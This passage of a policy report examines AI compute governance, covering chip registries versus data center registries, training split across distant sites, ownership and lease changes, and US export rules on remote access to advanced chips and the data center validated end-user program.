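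Most false alarms under this duty would come from old lists. At $3 billion a month, AWS would receive about 60,000 GPUs, or 2,000 a day. If chips left the warehouses at the same rate, a two-week-old list would include 28,000 that were no longer there. Inspectors should therefore ask for a new list on the day of the visit, along with the delivery notes for everything that has left. False reassurance is a worse problem, because an owner who wants to hide a warehouse won't declare it.

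The other remedy is to make owners explain any chip that has been silent for too long, such as the 90 days suggested for Megaspeed's deliveries. This needs a chip registry with delivery dates and a system that receives the chips' replies. Silence would then raise a question about every registered chip, including those in undeclared warehouses. Software pings are cheap, but someone has to read the explanations and visit the doubtful sites, and the number of explanations could be enormous. If an owner receives $r$ chips a month, each waits $W$ months for power, and the limit is $L$ months, the number of overdue chips at any time is

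$$O = r \times (W - L)$$

With 60,000 chips a month, a wait of six months and a limit of three, 180,000 chips would be overdue although every one of them was in the right warehouse. A limit of six months would remove these false alarms, but it would also give anyone who diverted a chip three more months before an official asked about it. It would be better to keep the shorter limit and let the owner explain a whole delivery at once, with a warehouse address and an expected date for power. AWS would then file perhaps one explanation a month instead of 60,000. (The Chip Security Act would not impose this on Amazon's American warehouses, since it covers exports and transfers abroad.)

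Owners have a financial reason to keep the wait short. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so $5 billion of idle racks lose roughly $70 million to $140 million in value each month. An owner who accepts that loss for a year should be able to name the building where the racks will be installed.

The storage list would also make the silence rule easier to apply. If 179,000 of the 180,000 overdue chips were on the list for a declared warehouse, inspectors could check a few hundred of those at random and spend most of their time on the other 1,000, which are not on any storage list.

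## Clusters split across several sites

If an owner splits AI chips across several smaller sites, a register of large data centers may list none of those sites, even when the chips train a single model together. This is a main reason Scher and Thiergart called an appendix to their 2024 report "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers".

### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart consider a state that has the money and skill to cheat on an AI treaty while another state checks its compliance. They argue that such a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips. The cluster would need only about 6 MW, and they cite an estimate that some 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW. The chips themselves don't look distinctive. The newest ones need liquid cooling, which might reveal a site, but some H100s need only air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could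 disguise the difference.

They also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI, so most buildings on a list of data centers would contain no AI chips. Some would house classified networks that a government would not want foreigners to inspect. Inspectors who got in would still have to find out which chips were there and how they were being used.

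Their remaining argument is that an overseer can start recording AI chips at the few plants that make them, whereas data centers have no similar bottleneck.

### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the problem with 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Suppose a regulator registers every site of 10 MW or more. Each of the 20 draws about 6 MW, so none of them has to register, although together they draw 120 MW. (The lapsed US order would have missed them too, because it covered only clusters in a single data center.)

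The result changes if the rule adds up what each owner has. Let $P_i$ be the power that an owner's chips draw at site $i$, and $T$ the threshold. A site rule looks at the largest site, and an ownership rule looks at the sum:

$$\max_i P_i \ge T \quad \text{(site rule)} \qquad \sum_i P_i \ge T \quad \text{(ownership rule)}$$

With a threshold of 10 MW, the site rule compares it with 6 MW and the ownership rule compares it with 120 MW.

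| Rule | What the regulator would see |
|---|---|
| Register sites of 10 MW or more | Nothing |
| Register sites of 1 MW or more | Twenty sites of 6 MW, with no sign of a connection |
| Register owners with 10 MW or more in total, if one company owns all the chips | One owner with 120 MW |
| The same ownership rule, if four unrelated companies own five sites each | Four owners with 30 MW each |

Lowering the site threshold to 1 MW would bring all 20 sites into the register, along with thousands of others, but the entries would not show that these 20 are connected.

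An ownership rule only works if the regulator knows which companies belong to the same group, since a group may hold its chips through many subsidiaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares dividing a training run to financial structuring, which means splitting a large sum so that each transaction stays below the amount a bank must report. To catch this, US banks have to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. The equivalent for computing power would be to add up the chips of a whole corporate group.

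The regulator also needs a way to check an owner's total across sites. A list of large sites doesn't help, because it leaves out the smaller sites that make up that total. With a chip registry, an official could count the chips listed under the owner's name. The count would include chips that never work together, but most overseers would want to talk to any company with 100,000 AI chips.

### How distant sites can train one model

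Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how every parameter should change. In data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The sites need to exchange their changes only once per step, when they average them to keep all the copies the same. Other methods divide a single calculation among many chips. Those chips have to exchange results many times per step, so developers keep them close together.

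One limit is bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. If a site has to send $S$ gigabits of changes every $H$ steps, and a step takes $t$ seconds, the link must carry on average

$$B = \frac{S}{H \times t}$$

For a model with 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, $S$ is 192 gigabits. If a step takes four seconds, exchanging changes after every step requires 48 Gbit/s, while exchanging them every 24 steps requires 2 Gbit/s. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can then produce a worse model.

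A faster link doesn't remove the delay between sites. A signal needs at least 10 ms to travel 1,000 km of fiber and back. That hardly matters if the sites exchange data once every four seconds, but a method with 1,000 exchanges per step would spend at least 10 seconds of each step waiting. Delay can leave chips idle even with data parallelism. The chips normally send the changes for one part of the model while they calculate the next, and they have to wait if the exchange takes longer than the calculation. According to the simulation study *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), this waiting can significantly reduce the useful work of GPUs in data centers tens to hundreds of kilometers apart.

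### What developers have achieved

In 2023, Google was already training Gemini Ultra across several data centers, combining "superpods" of 4,096 of its own chips each. Each superpod held one copy of the model, according to *Multicluster training*, a researcher's collection of notes. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates of 12 to 19 superpods, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained this way, but the distances between their data centers are not public.

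Meta has published more detail in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). The company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several. It uses data parallelism between buildings, and only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between them. For 99% of messages between buildings, the delay is at most 85 microseconds. Light travels about 17 km through fiber in that time, so the buildings are close together. For its next models, Meta wants to connect regions that may be more than 200 km apart.

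In 2025 Nvidia reported training a model with 340 billion parameters over a longer distance, using 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The GPUs at each site first combined their own changes to the model, so only the combined result had to be sent between the sites. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of GPUs. Nvidia sells the equipment for such networks, so it has an interest in a good result, but it published the measured round-trip delay (21 ms) and the utilization of the chips, which fell from 51% to 49%.

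Nvidia's sites stayed synchronized, while Google DeepMind has tried to make data centers more independent with a method called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). In the latest version, each site keeps training without waiting for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes dividing the model into 24 fragments and exchanging each fragment once every 24 steps. In tests, models with up to 9 billion parameters were as good as those trained conventionally. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

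Other groups have worked with connections or computers that they didn't control. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model that participants trained over ordinary internet links as computers joined and left. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) covers a small model trained on three different supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the work, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23% higher than that of a model trained in a single place.

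| Run | Model size | Sites | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 340 billion parameters | Two, about 1,000 km apart | Almost 4% of speed |
| Douillard | 12 billion | Four US regions | Not given for this run; average benchmark score of 64.1% against 64.4% in related tests |
| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | Participants on ordinary internet links | "Broadly competitive" with centrally trained models of similar size |
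| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | One small model | Three supercomputers | Perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 |

None of these runs fully tests the twenty-site example. Meta's run used enough chips but spanned only short distances, and Nvidia's covered the distance with only 3% of the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state determined to break a treaty could easily afford a split that cost 30% more than training in one place, though the 30% is illustrative, not measured. Still, most results since 2024 support their expectation that distance would become less of an obstacle.

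### How well the arguments hold up

Small sites are hard to detect, but this matters mainly when an operator wants to hide. An honest operator with 6 MW would already have to report under the European rules. Most companies that train across sites today need more power, cooling or space than a single location can supply, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains, and aren't trying to stay small.

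Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites. The sites would average more than 800 MW each, so a facility registry would be very unlikely to omit them. Epoch AI also thinks developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the internet on many small computers is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models. However, it concludes that the groups doing this are unlikely to collect enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade. That is reassuring about volunteers and startups, but a state could buy or make its own chips.

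Chips are closer than buildings to what a treaty would regulate, though the 80% figure is probably out of date because AI has taken up a growing share of new data centers since 2024. A chip registry could also become too broad. Scher and Thiergart concede that if developers could pool consumer gaming GPUs for large training runs, monitoring would extend into private homes. Older chips matter too, because DeepMind's method can combine different generations of hardware in one run. If chips were removed from the registry after a few years, some would still be useful for training.

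The case for counting chips at the factory is strongest for chips that haven't been made yet. A factory's output shows how many chips should exist, but not where earlier ones went. Inspectors also need access to the factory. China's Huawei makes AI chips in large numbers, and a foreign overseer would need China's consent to count them there.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds an argument for chip registries. Training across many sites is less efficient, so it takes more chips for the same result. If the 30% extra cost went entirely into hardware, a developer would need 130,000 chips instead of 100,000, and a registry covering most of the world's chips would be more likely to show that some were missing. If owners also had to verify their chips' locations, a large group that stopped reporting would be a warning. Rahman concludes that size thresholds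 for clusters are not enough alone, but that chip registries combined with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could make it possible to monitor split training again.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a more pessimistic researcher, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it in general would require an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. This would be a serious problem if any computer could contribute usefully to the largest models, but the strongest results so far still come from data center chips.

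### One cluster or twenty

Suppose a chip registry correctly lists 5,000 chips at each of 20 addresses, and every chip passes a location check. The overseer knows where all 100,000 chips are, but the entries would be the same whether the chips were training one model or serving customers of 20 unrelated businesses. For this reason, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats a cluster's configuration as a separate thing to verify. One approach it discusses, encrypting the connections between chips, could help establish which chips work together, but the paper says this still needs research.

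Records from the sites may provide some evidence sooner. A facility registry could ask each operator which other sites it has dedicated links to and how much data they can carry. If all 20 sites had leased fast lines to each other, an official would have good reason to ask what the lines were for. Power records could also suggest a single project, for example if all 20 sites went to nearly full load in the same week and stopped together three months later.

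Both clues have innocent explanations. Cloud companies connect their data centers to make backups and move customers' work between them, and many sites are busy all the time. Sites may also exchange model parameters for reasons other than staying below a threshold. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a shared prototype by sending each other parameters because they couldn't share their data. Scher and Thiergart themselves think it would probably be difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing if a state were trying to mislead the inspectors.

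Network records also become less informative as training needs less communication. A conventional run at 198 Gbit/s needs unusual links between sites, but Douillard notes that data centers can reach 2 to 5 Gbit/s with the connections they already have. If training needed only that much, a list of links fast enough for it would include almost every pair of data centers.

An overseer could limit the speed of the links instead of just recording them. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The outside connection would be fast enough to send a model's answers to its users but too slow to send the changes that training produces. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any of the owner's code. But methods like DiLoCo make it harder to choose the right speed, because they narrow the gap between the speeds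 needed for training and for answering users.

It may be unclear which sites belong to a cluster. In one of the DeepMind team's tests, four groups of chips trained a model throughout, and up to 12 more joined whenever they were idle. The extra groups cut the training time by 38%. On the three supercomputers, sites dropped out four times without losing any training data. A quarterly list of clusters would capture only the sites taking part on one day, so it could be out of date even if no hardware had moved.

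### When an owner moves a cluster

An owner can also take a cluster apart and rebuild it elsewhere. Suppose an owner moves 100,000 H100s from one building to the 20 smaller sites. In a registry with a 10 MW threshold, one large entry disappears and no new ones replace it. The disappearance is a useful clue, but it happens only if the registry records installed equipment rather than the building's capacity.

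With a 1 MW threshold, the official would see one site shrink by 120 MW and 20 others appear or grow by 6 MW each. The matching totals would hint that the hardware had moved but, as with the European reports, scrapping hardware at one site and buying new hardware for the others would produce the same figures.

An official can use serial numbers to tell these cases apart. If the owner reports the move, searching the chip registry for every chip whose previous address was the old building will return all 20 new sites. The chips may no longer work together, though. A cloud company replacing old hardware might have sold it in 20 lots to unrelated buyers, in which case the registry would show 20 new owners. If it shows one owner at all 20 sites, the official should ask about the links between the sites.

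If the owner doesn't report the move, the chip registry will still list the old address. An inspector who visits it will quickly notice if the building is empty, and can find a partial removal by asking for a random sample of serial numbers. Watching the exits of one known building is also much easier than searching for 20 unknown ones.

The missing chips may reappear when a buyer registers one, when someone sends one in for repair, or when one responds to a location check. Unlike a facility registry, chip tracking records each chip's history, so an overseer who finds a single chip 800 km from its recorded building has reason to ask about all the others that were there.

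A facility registry gives better warning when an owner does the opposite and combines 20 small clusters in one large building, because the building has to be ready first. A chip registry would not show the move until the owner reported the transfers, which would be only 14 days ahead even under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Domestic rules and determined states

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement would probably benefit from monitoring both data center construction and the chips themselves. They think monitoring data centers may be enough where the parties are not very adversarial, as with domestic regulation. They expect chip tracking to be more useful for checking on another state, because that state could build secret data centers and train models across them.

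This seems right for companies like Meta, which has publicly described how it trains across buildings. A domestic regulator can require such a company to declare which of its sites work together, punish it for a false answer, and hear from employees who know the answer is false. A foreign government has much less leverage over a state that runs its own facility registry and can leave a site off the list. If the foreign government has counted the chips as they left the factory, it can at least ask that state to show where they are.

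## Changes of owner, tenant and remote user

An overseer can know where every chip is without knowing who can use it. The chips stay at their recorded address when someone buys the company that owns a cluster, takes over the cluster's lease or logs in from another country. The owner, operator, tenant and user can each change while the other three stay the same.

### Three changes that moved no chips

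Megaspeed was reportedly the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming company until it split off in 2023. Since 17 November 2023, the US has required a license for advanced chips going to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS confirmed this scope in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If the gaming company had still been Megaspeed's parent in 2024, chips bound for Malaysia would have needed a license. Whether the seller needed a license therefore depended on who owned the buyer, which neither a list of buildings nor a list of chips would show.

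In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese company that used Nvidia chips without buying them. The company rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data center, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the standard eight per server. Four of its engineers flew there from Beijing with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the trained model home. According to the Journal, it first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a company registered in Malaysia, so the name on the contract changed while the same people kept using the computers.

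In the United States, xAI uses chips that belong to Valor Compute Infrastructure, a financing vehicle, which is a company set up to own assets and raise money against them. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced $3.5 billion in financing for the vehicle, which was buying $5.4 billion of data center equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. A month later the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. The purchase gave the user of the chips a new parent company but did not require anyone to move or sell the chips.

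| | Megaspeed | Rented servers in Malaysia | Chips leased to xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No large stock of chips at the split; later Megaspeed and its subsidiary | Not named, with no reported change | The supplier, then Valor Compute Infrastructure |
| Operator | Later, the data centers where it rents space | The Malaysian data center, before and after | xAI, before and after the takeover |
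| Tenant | Later, Megaspeed | None, since the customer rented servers rather than space | None reported |
| User | Later, Megaspeed's cloud customers | The Chinese company, under a Singaporean and then a Malaysian name | xAI, before and after the takeover |
| What changed | Megaspeed's parent | The name on the contract | The owner, then the user's parent |
| Record that would change | A company-ownership filing | The operator's customer file | The chip registry for the purchase, a company-ownership filing for the takeover |

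Rules that add up the chips each company owns, like the one for clusters split across sites, work poorly when chips are leased. An accurate chip registry would count the equipment xAI leases toward Valor Compute Infrastructure, which trains no models, and leave it out of xAI's total. If a lessee stops paying, the owner can usually lease the same racks to someone else, and the registry entry would not change. A registry would need a separate field for the lessee, and the owner would have to update it whenever a lease began or ended.

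### Operators outside the United States

A government that wants a customer's name usually has to get it from the operator, and it has more leverage over an operator based in its own country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much of the world's computing power the United States could reach this way.

In mid-2024, the researchers used a standard question to ask the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool gave no clear result, they searched news and industry databases themselves, and they reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total reported value of $360 billion. For each project they recorded 26 variables, including the year of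 announcement, the investment, the intended use, any delays and the nationality of the companies and governments involved. Few projects had a published GPU count, so they used investment as a proxy for computing power.

| Nationality of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible |
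| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than one project in five, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of investment was 56%. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil:

$$0.54 + (0.46 \times 0.48) \approx 0.76$$

On that estimate, the US government could claim legal authority over about 76% of global capacity, through either the data centers' location or their operators. This would not amount to control, because the host country and the users' own governments may also have claims.

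The biggest weakness is that more than a third of the investment has no named operator, partly because planned data centers often don't have one yet. Public information about China is also thin, which probably inflates the American share. Searching for partnerships with large companies may have inflated it too, since the largest cloud companies are American. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment, but that total includes Chinese companies operating inside China.

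The dataset's definition of an operator includes any company that provides cloud services from a data center, even if another company runs the building. This report calls a cloud company that rents a hall a tenant. The dataset's definition is more useful for finding customer records, because the cloud company has the customers' names and the landlord often doesn't. But the dataset stops in the third quarter of 2024, so it can't show whether an operator has since been sold to a foreign buyer.

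### Reporting a sale

The chip registries proposed by CNAS and by Scher and Thiergart depend on someone, usually the owner, reporting each resale. A resale would be easier to check if both sides had to report it. Suppose one cloud company sells 800 chips to another. The seller files the serial numbers, the date and the buyer's name, and the buyer confirms receipt and gives the new address. The seller remains responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms, so it has a reason to get the buyer to confirm. If neither side reports the sale, the registry still lists the seller, which won't be able to produce the chips when an inspector asks for them. An unreported sale is harder to catch if the chips don't move, because the inspector will find them at the registered address and has to ask who owns them now.

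The United States introduced a limited transfer report in November 2026. Suppliers can send advanced chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the license that other buyers there need, but they have to report these deals to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required details as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product and its computing power, the quantity and the date. The list doesn't include serial numbers. If a company received 1,000 chips in March and 1,000 of the same model in May, and later sold 500, BIS couldn't tell from the reports which delivery those 500 came from.

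### Selling the company instead of the chips

Suppose a company in Singapore owns 5,000 H100s in a rented hall in Johor, and a Chinese group wants them. If the group buys the chips, the company has to report a transfer and the registry lists a new owner. If the group instead buys all the company's shares, the company still owns the chips and rents the same hall, so a rule that covers only chip sales does not require a report.

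A facility registry would probably miss the deal as well. The European form asks for the names of a data center's owner and operator, but not the companies or people who own them. In this example the buyer is taking over only their tenant.

The sale is most likely to show up in a filing about the company. Singapore requires most companies to keep a register of anyone who controls more than 25% of their shares or votes, and to file it with the company regulator. Law enforcement can see the register, but the public can't. An official who compared the register with a chip registry would see that 5,000 chips had a new controller. The chips are in Malaysia, though, so an official there would need Singapore's help.

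It would be simpler to record the ultimate parent in the chip registry and require an update whenever the parent changes. The monthly US reports already list the parents, but only as of the date of the deal.

### What the remote-access rule requires

A company can also rent chips from another country without changing who owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule announced in mid-November and in force since 19 November, covers this kind of access. Suppliers now need a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know that the chips are for a data center that will give "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according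 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

The threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For H100s working on 16-bit numbers, the threshold is

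$$N = \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

About 300 Blackwell chips would reach the threshold. The 2,300 in the Jakarta case total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, so if INF Tech still has access to most of them, the arrangement now needs a license. If the servers in the hard-drive case held H100s, they would be at about three times the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that a Biden-era rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license.

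BIS adds up the chips a customer can use but ignores how long the customer uses them. A customer with 800 H100s for one day is above the threshold, while one with 700 for a year is below it. The second customer gets about 320 times as much computing. At 40% of their top speed, 700 H100s would perform almost $10^{25}$ operations in a year, close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule is therefore better at limiting the size of a rented cluster than the amount of training a customer can do over time.

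The total covers all "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole, so splitting the chips between such sites doesn't lower it. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it. It is unclear from the text whether to count their chips together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

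### Who checks whom

The supplier has to check how the data center checks its customers. It needs enough information to judge whether the data center would notice direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and BIS expects the supplier to keep records of this assessment. The supplier must also tell the data center that a later change to a restricted use needs permission. If the data center can't or won't explain its checks, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead, or BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

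The data center, in turn, has to find out who owns its customers and sometimes whom those customers work for. The rule covers renting to a Singaporean company if that company is training models for a Chinese one, or just supplying models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may also affect companies that finance data centers abroad, so an owner that only leases out chips there would want to know who its lessee's customers are.

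These duties continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, then needs a license. A takeover could have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys a customer that rents 1,000 H100s, the customer then has an ultimate parent in China, although its contract hasn't changed. An operator that checked ownership only when the customer signed up would miss this.

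Data centers that already provided a significant volume of computing power to these companies must obtain a license by 17 February 2027; applying by then is not enough. A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, had already set license conditions requiring recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

### Whether BIS has the authority

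For years BIS took the opposite view. It concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that export rules don't cover providing computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale thinks this leaves it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

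BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because exporters already need a license to send these chips to Chinese companies abroad. That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because the supplier is still shipping hardware and export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with it. It is weaker for data centers that were already serving Chinese customers, because neither the location of the chips nor their use changes. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a license for such a data center would lift.

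BIS now says that some remote access was already illegal under the 2023 rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reads this as a retroactive ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, which covers cases where such a company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rules in this way to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The claims also fit poorly with BIS's guidance of May 2026. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, that guidance said bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the rules didn't have to stop using the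 chips they had.

On the narrower reading, the legality of the Jakarta arrangement could depend on whether INF Tech used more than half of the computing power. An investigator could look that up in the operator's customer records, but not in either registry.

### What customer records add to the registries

National Law Review describes a duty to obtain and keep records of customer checks rather than to send BIS a list of customers, so an official who wants the names will usually have to ask. A facility registry identifies the operator to ask, and a chip registry gives a total that the answer has to match. For any site at a given moment,

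$$R = \sum_j c_j + s + u + x$$

where $R$ is the number of registered chips at the site, $c_j$ the number assigned to customer $j$, $s$ the number the operator uses itself, $u$ the number standing idle and $x$ the number without an explanation. If the registry places 2,400 chips in a data center, and its records show 1,700 rented out, 200 in the operator's own use and 100 idle, the official can ask about the other 400. They may be under repair, or there may be a customer who isn't on the list. Without the registry, the operator's list would look complete at 2,000.

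A dated log of the most chips each customer had at once would be more useful than a quarterly customer list, and it would match how BIS sets its threshold. The log could also be short, because a customer needs at least 759 H100s to reach the threshold, so a site with 100,000 can't have more than 131 such customers at once. The operator could leave out thousands of small customers, which would also protect their privacy.

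Malaysia may soon have some of the totals for such a comparison. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Import figures don't show who rents the chips, so the ministry would still need the operators' customer files.

In the hard-drive case, even a complete customer file would have named only a company registered in Malaysia, and an official would still have had to trace that company's ownership filings back to China. If a customer is doing the work for someone else, there may be no ownership link between them. The operator can see which account logs in, but it mostly has to rely on the customer's word for who receives the finished model.

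## Export permits tied to a named data center

An operator has the strongest reason to answer questions about its site, owners and customers before it receives the chips. An export permit tied to a named data center uses this incentive and lets a government open records of the site and its chips at the same time. The United States created such a permit in 2024, made it part of a much larger system in January 2025, and abolished both in November 2026. Its current license requirements depend mainly on the destination country and where the buyer has its headquarters.

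### Approving the site first

BIS introduced the Data Center Validated End User program in the fall of 2024. A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship approved goods to it without a separate license for each order. BIS already had a general VEU program, dating from 2007. That program's public list shows each approved company, the goods it can receive and the addresses where it can receive them.

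To join the data center version, an operator had to tell BIS where the site was, who owned it, and who its current and potential customers were. The European form does not cover customers. The operator also had to describe its security, network and suppliers, and agree to let US officials inspect the site. Officials from several departments would assess the application.

The program also involved judging whether a building is secure enough to hold the chips, which neither registry does. That judgment no longer applies if the owner moves the chips to a building nobody has assessed. A permit based on site security therefore requires tracking moves within a country, which a rule based only on the country does not.

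BIS does not appear to have announced any data center approvals. The program had only about three months before BIS rewrote it. Few operators had much to gain from it, because advance approval does little for a buyer who can order chips without it. According to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), buyers in many Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries needed a license for any number of AI chips at the time, but buyers in Malaysia and Singapore did not.

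### Limits on where an operator could build

The AI Diffusion rule would have changed that. BIS announced it on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to meet most of its requirements, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule would have required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide, with generous exceptions for the United States and 18 allies and effectively none for Macau and 23 countries under a US arms embargo. Everywhere else, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, a large buyer would have needed either an approved status or a share of a national quota.

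The rule offered two kinds of approved status. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal" VEU and build in many countries under one approval. A "national" VEU could build in one named country, up to a limit that rose in stages to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s. Both kinds of approval went to a company rather than a building, though the company had to meet security standards at its sites.

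A universal VEU also had to keep its computing power in certain proportions. If $C$ is all its controlled computing power and $C_k$ the part in a country $k$ outside the allied group, the limits were

$$\frac{C_k}{C} \le 0.07 \qquad \frac{C_{\text{allies and US}}}{C} \ge 0.75 \qquad \frac{C_{\text{US}}}{C} \ge 0.50$$

The last limit applied only to American companies. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put up to 70,000, or 7%, in Malaysia. If it had 68,000 there, or 6.8%, and then retired old chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s in Texas, the Malaysian share would have risen to almost 7.2%, putting the company over the limit without any change in Malaysia.

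An inspector in Malaysia could not have discovered this. BIS would have needed the company's chip totals for every country on the same date. The rule's conditions partly met this need. Patel and colleagues list among them reports of chip installations, notice of transfers within a company, and an inventory every six months. A national VEU also had to provide a list of current customers.

Buyers without approved status would have shared a quota of about 49,900 H100 equivalents per country through 2027, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to 1,699 H100 equivalents per customer per year, wouldn't have counted toward the quota or needed a license, as long as BIS was notified. Because the limits were set in computing power, they would have allowed fewer of the newer chips. The national quota equaled about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s.

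Patel and colleagues considered the rule a case of regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An applicant had to meet 19 requirements and get approval from four departments, which is easier for a company with a large legal staff. The limits on location also suited companies that already had most of their chips in the United States. It is reasonable to say that the rule favored these companies, but that doesn't establish that they shaped it.

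BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Morrison Foerster notes that it was then unclear which parts were still valid, and BIS formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026. No operator ever had to keep its chips within the limits. The rule may still have influenced where chips went, since Bloomberg found that Megaspeed did most of its buying in the six weeks before the May deadline.

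### What changed in November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed both the universal and national versions of the data center validated end-user (VEU) program but kept the general VEU program. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a license requirement for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House.

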